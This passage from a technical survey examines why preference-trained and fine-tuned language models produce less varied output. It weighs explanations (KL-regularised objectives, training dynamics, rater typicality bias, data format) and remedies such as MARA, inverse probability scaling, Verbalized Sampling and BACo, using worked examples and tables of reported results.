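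Reward differences of this size can come from very mild preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, consider a case where raters prefer one answer over another by 51% to 49%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the two rewards should differ by ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability, the optimum of the training objective splits probability between them 69% to 31% at β = 0.05 and 98% to 2% at β = 0.01. The trained model therefore overstates the majority's preference even though the reward model is perfectly accurate. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse.

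They propose replacing the KL penalty with a bonus for entropy, a measure of how spread out the model's probabilities are. With a weight of 1 on this bonus, the optimum is proportional to exp(r) and reproduces the 51-49 split. In tests on two models, a version of the bonus adapted to text that resembles natural language shrank the gap between the model's output and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%. The weight is essential because, as GX-Chen and colleagues show, a small entropy bonus exaggerates reward differences just as a small KL penalty does.

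### Reversing the KL penalty

Some researchers attribute narrow outputs to the direction of the KL penalty, which matters because KL divergence isn't symmetric. The standard version, KL(π ‖ π₀), is called reverse KL and is often said to settle on one mode, or cluster of likely answers. Forward KL, KL(π₀ ‖ π), severely penalises a model for assigning almost no probability to any answer the reference model would produce, so it is often said to cover every mode.

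According to GX-Chen and colleagues, these reputations come from a different problem. If someone fits a curve with one peak to data with two, reverse KL picks a peak and forward KL stretches across both. A language model is flexible enough to reproduce both peaks, and then either divergence leads to the same fit. In preference training, moreover, the divergence is only a penalty attached to a reward. Using forward KL as the penalty changes the optimum to

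π(y) = β · π₀(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Equal rewards still leave the reference model's ratios untouched. The table shows the probability of A in the running example when it earns 0.1 more than the other answers.

| β | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
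| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.94 |

Forward KL slows the concentration but doesn't prevent it. At β = 0.01, the other three answers share almost 6% of the probability, compared with less than 0.01% under reverse KL. That would benefit someone who draws hundreds of samples, but a set of five would still be mostly A.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, nevertheless report that forward KL and a related symmetric divergence preserved more varied solutions to mathematics and database-query problems. Their method also separates the penalty from the reward. Before training, they sample the reference model on every problem and set aside those it nearly always solves. On the remaining problems, they train for reward with no penalty. On the set-aside problems, they drop the reward and train only to stay close to the reference model, using the reference model's stored correct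 answers. The optimum on those problems is therefore the reference model itself. Li and colleagues describe this as rehearsal, and it's a good reason to expect less forgetting, but the objective differs from the one GX-Chen and colleagues analysed.

### Changing the rewards instead

GX-Chen and colleagues propose keeping the penalty and adjusting the rewards so that the optimum is varied. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), works on each batch of sampled answers:

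1. Choose a reward threshold above which an answer counts as good. If rewards have no natural cut-off, use an upper percentile of the batch.
2. Among the good answers, find the one that the reference model considers most likely. This is the anchor, z.
3. Replace the reward of every good answer y with r(z) + β · log[ π₀(z) / π₀(y) ].
4. Leave the other rewards alone and train as usual.

In the running example, all four answers are good and A is the anchor. If A scores 1 and β is 0.1, the new rewards are 1 for A, 1.03 for B, 1.07 for C and 1.14 for D. The added amounts exactly offset the differences in probability under the reference model. D starts out four times less likely than A, and its extra 0.14 multiplies its odds relative to A by exp(0.14/0.1), or about 4. Substituting the new rewards into the formula for π\* gives each answer the same weight, 0.4 · exp(1/0.1), so each has a probability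 of 0.25. The result would be the same if A had originally scored 0.1 more than the rest, because MARA removes score differences above the threshold.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that an even split also retains the most probability in the worst case if some correct answers later become unusable. Losing the base model's two most likely answers would leave it with a probability of 0.3, while the even split would keep 0.5.

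However, the split is even over texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a hundred acceptable wordings would get a hundred shares. MARA also raises the probability of only the answers that appear in a batch, so it can't bring back answers the model has stopped producing.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA on three tasks. In the simplest, they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to output 1 or 2 at random in a set format, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across a range of β values, all but one of the runs with the ordinary objective ended up giving a single number, usually 1. With MARA, many runs gave the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format.

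The ordinary runs are hard to reconcile with the theory, under which equal rewards should have left the ratio of 1s to 2s unchanged. The starting model favoured 1, so a run that ended on 2 can't have been at the optimum. Something about the training process must have contributed to that result.

For the second task, they trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests from real chatbot users, using a reward model to score its answers, and tested it by sampling ten answers to each prompt from NoveltyBench. The comparison methods were GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and RLOO, a similar method. A different reward model scored the test answers.

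| Model | Test reward | Distinct n-grams | Embedding distance | Distinct answers in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised test reward and variety of wording, but embedding distance didn't recover, and the reverse-KL version had the lowest embedding distance of any model. The standard error on the number of distinct answers is about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version stands out on that measure. GRPO and RLOO had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so this is a poor test of whether MARA can prevent a severe collapse.

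The third task was drug discovery, with a model that writes molecules as strings of characters. The reward combined predicted binding to a target protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, and gave each version 10,000 reward evaluations. In the main results, which covered two reward functions and two quality thresholds, REINVENT found 4% to 12% more unique high-scoring molecules with MARA than without it. MARA did not consistently improve two broader measures of structural variety. On one reward function at the lower threshold, for example, REINVENT found 59 well-separated clusters of molecules with MARA and 67 without it. The advantage in unique molecules also reversed in some comparisons when the researchers changed how heavily REINVENT weighted the reward.

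### Collapse during training

In January 2026, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offered an explanation that could cover the runs that settled on one number. It concerns the path that training takes and would apply even without a KL penalty. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. They show that

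d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

The model learns only from the answers it samples, so the average update for an answer is its advantage multiplied by its probability. Suppose the model is wrong half the time and otherwise gives one of four correct answers, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, the average reward is 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.5. The update is 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10 for A and 0.025 for D. A's probability therefore grows faster than D's, although both answers are equally good, and the wider gap makes the next update more unequal.

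Collapse is not inevitable under this objective, although Sinha and colleagues say it is. If all four answers are correct and the model makes no mistakes, every advantage is zero and the exact gradient does not change the model. With a KL penalty, the optimum has finite ratios, and exact optimisation would stop there.

Lochab and colleagues describe the same problem more carefully. They note that, without a penalty, a model that always gives one correct answer scores as well on the RLVR objective as one that divides its probability among all of them, so the objective permits collapse but doesn't cause it. They attribute the narrowing to sampling during training. Common answers appear more often in each batch and receive more reinforcement, while an answer whose probability is far below one over the batch size usually doesn't appear at all and can't recover. In a small simulation that started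 with equal probabilities, GRPO amplified whichever correct answer happened to be ahead until the model collapsed onto it.

Sinha and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability, estimated as its share of the sampled group. If ten samples split 4-3-2-1 among outcomes A, B, C and D, and each sample has a reward of 1, the scaled rewards per sample are 2.5, 3.3, 5 and 10. The total for each outcome is then 10, regardless of how often it appeared. Under exact training, the model converges to probabilities proportional to the original rewards. If the reward is 1.1 for A and 1 for the others, A's probability converges to 0.27 rather than nearly 1.

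The researchers tested the method on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with many valid solutions, using a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. Compared with ordinary GRPO, scaling raised the share of valid solutions that the trained model found from 16% to 44% on causal graphs, from 32% to 90% on three-dimensional structures and from 10% to 61% on logical expressions. These large gains depend on the settings. On causal graphs, the share ranged from 18% to 44% as the researchers varied the group size and the lower limit on estimated probabilities, which keeps very rare outcomes from receiving enormous rewards.

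They also ran a molecule test, in which scaling increased the number of high-scoring molecules from 5,695 to 7,371 at the lower threshold of one reward function. The target protein and reward formula differed from those in the MARA experiments, so the two methods' gains can't be compared directly.

Inverse probability scaling works on outcomes, so it avoids MARA's problem with multiple wordings. In a grid with two equally rewarded destinations, one reachable by 35 routes and the other by 7, ordinary GRPO ended up visiting only the first. The scaled version visited both about equally, though it used only a few of the routes to each. However, the method must recognise when two samples are the same outcome, which is easy for graphs but hard for essays.

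Making probabilities proportional to reward raises a further problem in preference training. It makes sense only if zero reward has a definite meaning, as it does when a wrong answer earns zero, but Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, but it would make the target distribution almost uniform and give bad answers nearly as much probability as good ones.

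### Does a KL penalty rule out collapse?

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, give a proof that seems to contradict this view. They train one model to write subtly flawed reasoning steps and another to detect them, with a KL penalty on both. If the reference model gives every possible output some probability, then so does π\*, because an exponential is never zero. They conclude that the trained model "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution".

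The proof is correct, but it doesn't show that the answers are likely. When A's reward is 0.1 higher at β = 0.01, D keeps a probability of about 0.00001, or one sample in 88,000. A language model gives every token some probability, so by this standard text-davinci-002 hadn't collapsed either when it gave nearly the same reply about bugs every time. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum concentrates on the outputs with the highest reward as the penalty's weight approaches zero. Their experiments used a weight of 0.01 for both the penalty and an added entropy bonus, so an expected reward higher by 1 multiplies an output's odds by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

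Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a general version of the reply for reasoning strategies in RLVR. For any target share below 1, the best strategy's share of the optimum reaches the target once its lead in reward, divided by β, passes a finite threshold. In the running example, a lead of about seven times β is enough to give any of the four answers, even D, a 99% share. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, that lead is 0.34. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula without rescaling, raters would need to prefer D to each alternative only 58% of the time.

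A higher β preserves more diversity, but it also keeps more of the reference model's bad answers. Suppose half of the reference model's output is bad and scores 1 point lower than the rest. At β = 1, the optimum still gives bad answers 27% of the time. At β = 0.1, they almost disappear. At that β, if answer A scored 0.01 higher than the other good answers, its share of the good answers would rise only from 40% to 42%, but a lead of 0.5 would raise it to 99%. So the standard objective can remove bad answers and keep the good ones varied, provided that the reward model scores the good answers almost equally.

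Training doesn't always follow the formula. Kirk and colleagues tried a heavier penalty, which should have protected per-input diversity but lowered it instead. The formula also can't explain the large diversity losses during SFT in Olmo 3, because SFT has no reward term. A model that fitted its SFT data perfectly would be exactly as varied as the example answers. For preference training, much depends on why a reward model would score one good answer well above another. One possible reason is that the judgements it learns from favour familiar text.

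## The view that the training data cause the narrowing

Narrow data can produce narrow output even under a sound objective. This is easiest to see in SFT: Olmo 3's Think models lost most of their diversity while learning to imitate just two other models. Preference data are a less obvious culprit, since raters compare two answers at a time and nobody asks them to judge variety. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that these comparisons still narrow a model, because raters prefer text that sounds familiar. (They are not the group that built NoveltyBench.)

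### Typicality bias

Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge easily processed text as more truthful. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference for conventional text typicality bias and add it to the reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π₀(y | x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability π₀ stands in for familiarity, because a base model has learned from a huge amount of text what typical writing looks like. Substituting this reward into the optimum of the standard objective, which is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/β), gives

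π\*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

In the running example, A, B, C and D are equally good, so without the bias toward familiar answers, training would leave their probabilities at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If α is twice β, the exponent is 3. Cubing the probabilities gives 0.064, 0.027, 0.008 and 0.001, which rescale to 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01. The effective number of answers falls from 3.3 to about 2.0, and A goes from four times as likely as D to 64 times as likely.

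The objective still matters, because the exponent depends on β as well as α. With a large enough KL penalty, the same biased raters would narrow the output only slightly.

### Evidence that raters favour familiar text

The main test uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating. They measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under a large base model, then estimated how strongly the difference predicted which answer got the higher helpfulness rating. This estimate, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to win than an answer one standard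 deviation less typical than its rival. When they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness, α was between 0.46 and 0.49.

In four other preference datasets, raters preferred the more probable answer 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. One of them, UltraFeedback, contains GPT-4's judgements, so the pattern isn't confined to human raters. But these comparisons don't hold quality constant, and HelpSteer does so only in part, because two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness. A clear answer may be both more probable and more helpful.

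The fitted α also can't go straight into the exponent, because the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, while the estimate uses the average per token. For a 100-token answer, the average is a hundredth of the total, so the relevant α is about 0.006. At β = 0.05, the exponent is then only 1.11, and the running example would keep 3.2 of its 3.3 effective answers. At β = 0.001, the exponent is 6.7 and only 1.3 effective answers remain. The HelpSteer result therefore makes typicality bias a plausible cause of severe narrowing only when the KL penalty is very light.

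Typicality bias also cannot explain losses that occur before preference training. Zhang and colleagues had 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models continue poems, and measured diversity by embedding distance, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%, the SFT version 20.8% and the DPO version 10.8%, so 71% of the fall occurred during SFT. A direct test of the theory would be to train one model on ordinary preferences and another on preferences corrected for typicality, then compare their diversity. Zhang and colleagues leave correcting biased reward models to future work.

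### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Their remedy, Verbalized Sampling, requires no training. The user prompts the model for, for example, five responses to a request, each with a numerical probability. Software can then choose among them at random or according to those probabilities. In one version, the user asks only for responses with a probability below 0.10, and lowering that threshold increases diversity.

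The reasoning is that a collapsed model gives the most typical reply to each prompt, and different prompts have different typical replies. Suppose a model always answers A. Asked for four answers, it might always return the list A, B, C and D, and choosing from that list at random would give 4 effective answers. If it also stated the base model's probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, sampling with them would reproduce the base model's distribution, with 3.3 effective answers. In theory, then, the list makes the output diverse, and the stated probabilities make it more faithful to the base model.

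A test with US states fits this account. Zhang and colleagues counted how often each state's name appears in a large web corpus, as a stand-in for what a base model learns. The KL divergence from those frequencies was 0.44 for GPT-4.1's plain lists and 0.13 for its stated probabilities. The plain lists named every state equally often, so they were more diverse but less like the corpus.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much diversity as asking for one answer at a time. The table separates the effect of the list from the effect of the probabilities.

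| Measure | One answer | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 stories: diversity | 19.0 | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| GPT-4.1 stories: quality | 59.7 | 54.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 jokes: diversity | 27.0 | 58.0 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1 jokes: quality | 84.3 | 83.3 | 83.4 |
| Poems: human-rated diversity, 1 to 4 | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories: human-rated diversity, 1 to 4 | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
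| Jokes: human-rated diversity, 1 to 4 | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Valid answers found to open questions | 10% | 64% | 67% |

Most of the gain on jokes and open questions comes from asking for a list. For poems and stories, human raters noticed an extra benefit from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) independently compared the two prompts on simple questions with many answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with a plain request for all answers and 87.2% with a request for probabilities. Llama 8B's coverage was 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

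Large models can avoid the loss of story quality. When GPT-4.1 wrote its lists over several turns of a conversation, story diversity was 30.8 and story quality was 58.9, a quality score nearly as high as for single answers. GPT-4.1 mini did worse, and its story quality fell from 50.1 to 43.4 under the standard prompt. Generating five candidates also takes longer and costs more than generating one.

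Zhang and colleagues checked two other alignment gains. On 300 factual questions, the top answer was right 31.0% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 32.9% with Verbalized Sampling. On 353 harmful requests sent to six models, the refusal rate fell from 98.2% to 97.5%, a difference smaller than the reported spread in either figure.

On the Tülu 3 poems, the method kept diversity at around 30% after every stage of training. After DPO this was 66.8% of the base model's level, compared with 23.8% for the ordinary prompt. A model writing a list has its earlier entries in context and can avoid repeating them, while a base model sampled independently cannot, so the 66.8% does not show that prompting restored two-thirds of the lost distribution. The method would also work whatever had caused the narrowing, so its success is not evidence for typicality bias.

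Some evidence suggests that fine-tuned models retain information about alternatives they rarely produce. *CogGym* (2026), a comparison of human and machine judgements, asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to predict the distribution of people's answers, and ran it ten times on each question. In the vast majority of experiments, the prediction was closer to the human distribution than the ten answers were. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency in most general-purpose models on nine behavioural tasks. Centaur-70B, which was trained on data from psychology experiments, was an exception, ranking second when sampled and last when asked to describe the distribution.

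Training on human data also helped in Zhang and colleagues' experiments. They had one model try to persuade another, which was playing a person, to give to charity, and compared the donations with real ones. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the average score was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.20 and 0.25 with two versions of Verbalized Sampling. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 0.12 after fine-tuning on human replies.

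### Fine-tuning on varied human answers

Skobelev and colleagues turned this remedy into a general argument. If narrow output comes from a mismatch between the model and the people it should represent, enough examples from those people ought to remove it. Their theorem concerns the collision probability C, or its similarity-based version for long answers. For a target distribution p and a model q,

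| C(p) − C(q) | ≤ √KL( p ‖ q )

The proof uses total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. The average of a quantity between 0 and 1 can't differ between the two distributions by more than this distance. Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to the square root of half the KL divergence. Collisions involve pairs of answers, and the divergence for independent pairs is twice that for single answers, so the collision probability can differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

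KL( p ‖ q ) is also the amount by which the model's SFT loss, measured on the whole target population, exceeds the lowest possible loss. Successful SFT therefore pushes the diversity error towards zero. If the target is the four-answer distribution, with C = 0.30, and the divergence is 0.01, the model's C must lie between 0.20 and 0.40, which means between 2.5 and 5 effective answers. This guarantee is loose, and it weakens for longer texts because divergence adds up over tokens. An average excess loss of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over 100 tokens, and the theorem then allows any collision probability.

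With limited data, the error can go either way. Skobelev and colleagues imagine fitting the same model many times to fresh samples and split the average excess in C into three parts:

variance + squared bias + 2 Σ p(y) · b(y)

where b(y) is the average error in the probability of y. Variance always increases repetition. Suppose the target splits evenly between two answers, and one fitted model gives 60-40 while another gives 40-60. They are right on average, but each has a collision probability of 0.52 instead of 0.50. Squared bias can't be negative either. The last part is positive if the models tend to overrate answers that are already common and negative if they underrate them, and when negative it can outweigh the rest.

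They checked this on two artificial languages with known probabilities, training 10,000 small transformers on each. In one language, the models started from random weights, and they were too varied with the smallest samples and too repetitive with most larger ones. In the other, they first trained the models to favour a few common tokens. Even there, variance and squared bias accounted for most of the excess repetition, and the last part contributed at most 31%.

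The survey experiment used four small instruction-tuned models from the Gemma and Qwen families and three surveys, two American and one international. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a question with a fixed set of answers. The experiment measured the ratio of the model's collision probability to that of real respondents, so 1 is the human level. Before fine-tuning, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92, while Qwen3.5-2B was close to 1. After fine-tuning on more than about 3,000 examples, all twelve combinations of model and survey stayed within 10% of 1. Fine-tuning on fewer examples could move the ratio away from 1. On one American survey, Qwen3.5-2B's ratio rose to 2.22 before it recovered.

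For code, Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by counting the edits needed to turn one Python program's syntax tree into another's. They sampled 32 programs for each of 2,647 problems and compared them with solutions that people had submitted. Before fine-tuning, the median ratio of model variety to human variety ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, with the two Gemma models below 1 and the two Qwen models above it. Fine-tuning on accepted human solutions moved all four medians closer to 1. The comparison includes every program that parses as Python, whether or not it solves the problem, so some of the Qwen models' initial excess variety may have come from incorrect programs.

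These results are good evidence that SFT doesn't inherently narrow a model, but a ratio of 1 doesn't mean the model gives the right answers. Reversing the four probabilities in the running example, so that D has 0.4 and A has 0.1, leaves the collision probability unchanged. The survey result also seems to conflict with *Aligned but Flattened*, where SFT on human survey answers made models flatter. Part of the conflict may come from measurement. Zhang, Xu and Zhang measured differences between countries, and a model could match the spread of opinion within each group while giving every group much the same mix. That wouldn't explain why their models chose the most common answer more often than people did.

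For assistants, the harder problem is finding suitable data. A survey offers thousands of human answers to one question, while an SFT dataset usually has one answer per prompt, often written by another model. Skobelev and colleagues also limit their claim to SFT, noting that collecting more preference data does not remove the effects of biased preferences or of the preference objective. They mainly measure diversity and leave open whether the fine-tuned models remained as helpful and safe as before.

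### Why a higher temperature recovers so little

If typicality bias only raised the base model's probabilities to a power, a higher temperature could reverse it. In the running example, where each answer is a single token, sampling at temperature 3 would turn 0.64, 0.27, 0.08 and 0.01 back into 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. But Thennal D K and Hatzel found that a higher temperature added little variety to the stories Olmo 3 wrote after preference training.

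Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, trace the difficulty to the probabilities of individual tokens. Across 14 models, they found that a few good tokens have most of the probability, while the other good ones are in a long tail with many bad ones. Suppose one good token has a probability of 0.96, three others have 0.01 each, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens have 0.000001 each. Temperature 2, which takes the square root of each probability and then rescales, would raise the nonsensical tokens' combined probability from 1% to 89%.

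Common filters are designed to cut off this tail. Top-k keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, top-p keeps the most likely tokens up to a set total probability, and min-p drops any token whose probability is too small relative to that of the most likely token. All three rely on good tokens ranking above bad ones. To test whether they do, Banayeeanzade and colleagues completed the text after each candidate token and had a judge model assess the result. They then built an ideal filter that admitted only the tokens judged valid, and applied it to two steps of generation. Its outputs had an average embedding distance of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, 0.29 for min-p and 0.25 for top-p, with each filter tuned to keep at least 80% of outputs valid. Results varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.12 to 0.15.

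Small losses of diversity multiply over a long answer. Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that token probabilities fall geometrically with rank and that temperature is low enough to exclude nearly all invalid output. They prove that, under these conditions, each point with several valid continuations at least halves the share of valid answers that the model effectively covers. Ten such points would leave at most about a thousandth. This explains why temperature is a poor remedy, but it doesn't show that the training data cause the narrowing, because they don't establish whether pretraining, SFT or preference training creates the problem.

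### Removing the chat template

Some of the missing variety returns when a prompt looks less like a conversation. Assistants normally receive requests inside a chat template, a set of markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave five fine-tuned models the same requests with and without the template. Diversity was higher without it in 41 of 45 comparisons. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the template doubled the embedding distance between completions of a short story, from 0.19 to 0.38. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones, or with plain speaker labels, recovered much less diversity. In a related test, asking for creativity inside the template raised story diversity only from 0.20 to 0.23, although it worked well for travel recommendations.

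The weights are the same in both conditions, so training can't have erased this variety. But removing the template also removes much of what training achieved. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that Yun and colleagues fine-tuned on the Tülu 3 SFT data, removing the template lowered the IFEval score from 0.31 to 0.16 and the GSM8K score from 0.39 to 0.24, leaving both slightly below the base model's scores.

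In a different version of the experiment, the researchers left the template out of both training and testing. The model scored 0.31 on IFEval and 0.44 on GSM8K, with no loss in performance. Its outputs were also more varied than the template model's on all six tasks measured by embedding distance, though only slightly on two sets of short stories. The format of the training data therefore seems to cause some of the narrowing, and developers may be able to change it with little effort. The experiment tested only SFT on one small model, so it is unclear whether the benefit would survive preference training.

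### Combining the base model and the assistant

In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use the base model to restore variety. In a pilot test with ten samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B gave 8.1 distinct answers with an average reward score of 1.3, while its assistant version gave 2.6 with a score of 7.6. Their method, BACo, uses both models to write a single answer. In its best version, the assistant supplies punctuation and formatting. The base model supplies the next token wherever the probability of its own top choice is below a set threshold, a sign that several continuations are plausible, and the assistant supplies the rest. Raising the threshold makes the base model write more of the text.

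BACo improved a combined measure of diversity and quality by 21.3% over the strongest competing method that needs no training. It also gave more varied answers than the assistant at the same level of accuracy on GSM8K. In a control experiment on NoveltyBench prompts, Wang and colleagues scored each method by the area under its diversity-quality curve. BACo scored 0.474, the assistant alone scored 0.200, and two assistants combined by BACo's rule scored 0.014. Choosing between the base model and the assistant at random scored 0.451, which suggests that the variety depends more on including a base model than on the rule.

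Four human annotators found BACo's answers more diverse than the assistant's on 79% of NoveltyBench prompts and 64% of prompts from real conversations. They also rated BACo's answers higher for quality, at 4.0 against 2.8 out of 5 on NoveltyBench. That advantage may be inflated, because the assistant seems to have been run at a raised temperature. Its answers in this comparison had a reward score of 5.9, well below the 7.6 in the pilot test.

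The method requires access to both models' weights or outputs, and developers of commercial assistants rarely offer the base model. At settings that favour diversity, answers tend to stop too early. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that greater variety could amplify harmful output and recommend ordinary content filters. This risk is greater than with Verbalized Sampling because the base model, which generates part of each answer, has had no safety training.

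## The view that little of value is lost

Base models produce a lot of text that nobody would want, so a fall in variety after fine-tuning may largely be a fall in errors. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) gives an example in which one of a base model's five replies to a question is a block of computer data. Defenders of this view argue that fine-tuned models give more distinct answers than base models once researchers exclude the bad ones. They also argue that fine-tuned models write longer answers, so a single reply can hold the viewpoints that a base model spreads over many samples.

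### Counting only valid answers

Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, measure what they call effective semantic diversity. For K samples g from the same prompt, it is

| { S(g) : V(g) = 1 } | / K

where V(g) is 1 if the sample is valid and S(g) is its meaning. The formula counts the different meanings among the valid samples and divides by the number of all samples, valid or not.

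Suppose ten samples from a base model are A, A, B, B, C and five failures, while ten from a fine-tuned model are six As, two Bs, a C and a D. If only distinct valid answers count, the base model scores 3/10 and the fine-tuned model 4/10. If each failure also counted as a new answer, the base model would score 8/10. However, the fine-tuned model's valid answers are more alike. Only 29 of their 45 possible pairs (64%) differ, compared with 8 of 10 (80%) for the base model.

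Shypula and colleagues tested this on code because a computer can check both validity and meaning. They took 108 competitive programming problems and kept only the description of the input, so that any function of that input was acceptable. A program was valid if it ran without error and returned an output for every test input. Two programs had the same meaning if their outputs matched on every test input. They sampled 32 programs per task from Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 models at each stage of training, using three styles of prompt.

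Every kind of fine-tuning raised effective diversity above the base model's, by more than one standard deviation on average. Preference-tuned models also scored 0.77 standard deviations higher than SFT models. That lead came mainly from models with a reinforcement learning stage, as DPO's lead over SFT was not statistically significant. The reinforcement learning models were from the Tülu 3 family, which uses verifiable rewards, so the result doesn't reflect preference tuning alone.

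Among valid programs alone, preference-tuned models produced more repetitive output than SFT models, by about 1.3 standard deviations. Their overall diversity was higher only because many more of their programs ran. Karouzos and colleagues likewise found that part of the narrowing in Olmo 3 persisted among correct answers.

The validity test was lenient, since a program that returned its first input unchanged would pass. Under a stricter rule that required the output to be a list of fewer than 1,000 integers, the preference-tuned models' lead over SFT grew to 1.04 standard deviations. The raw code scores in the appendix do not help in judging how large these differences are in practice, because they show higher embedding diversity for fine-tuned models than for base models, the opposite of the main results. Some columns may be mislabelled.

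### How much weight quality gets

For stories there is no program to run, so Shypula and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate quality and similarity from 0 to 1. They gave each pair of stories the score

quality₁ × quality₂ × (1 − similarity)

and averaged over pairs. The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and the Tülu 3 models built on it, on 100 creative writing prompts. Each figure is a percentage, averaged over the three prompt styles.

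| Stage | Quality | Diversity, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. DPO then roughly halved diversity and raised quality by half, which left effective diversity unchanged. The larger models and the Llama 2 family fit this pattern. Across all four base models, effective diversity averages 9.1 before fine-tuning, 16.9 after SFT and 16.9 after DPO. These raw scores are hard to reconcile with the paper's significance tests, in which preference-tuned models are 1.5 standard deviations ahead of SFT models on the same task. The raw scores support the claim that fine-tuned models give more useful variety than base models, but not that preference training adds to the gain from SFT.

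The formula also gives quality more weight than diversity. Because it multiplies the quality of both stories, doubling quality raises the score as much as quadrupling diversity. A model with quality 0.9 and diversity 0.2 gets the same score, 0.16, as one with quality 0.45 and diversity 0.8. The experiment does not establish that users would accept that trade-off.

In a smaller set of experiments, Shypula and colleagues compared this formula with a hard cut-off, which gives full credit to pairs that pass both a quality and a diversity threshold and no credit to the rest. In creative and argumentative writing, preference-tuned models scored about half a standard deviation higher than SFT models under both rules. In brainstorming, where people particularly want variety, there was no significant difference under either rule. SFT models were already nearly as good at brainstorming, so preference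 tuning added little quality to make up for the lost variety.

The choice of quality scale can decide whether the base model or the assistant scores higher overall. In the pilot test by Wang and colleagues, the assistant's reward score was six times the base model's, while the base model gave three times as many distinct answers. Multiplying the two measures would put the assistant ahead. But reward scores have no natural zero, and adding 10 to all of them would reduce the assistant's reward advantage to about 1.6 times and put the base model ahead.

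### Several viewpoints in one answer

Lake and colleagues studied questions with more than one defensible answer. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, mostly for information or advice. For each prompt, they drew five answers from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model and five from its chat version. On the controversial questions, the chat model's answers were eleven times as long as the base model's and shared more words with one another. GPT-4 rated the chat model's answers 4.78 out of 5 for helpfulness and the base model's 2.21.

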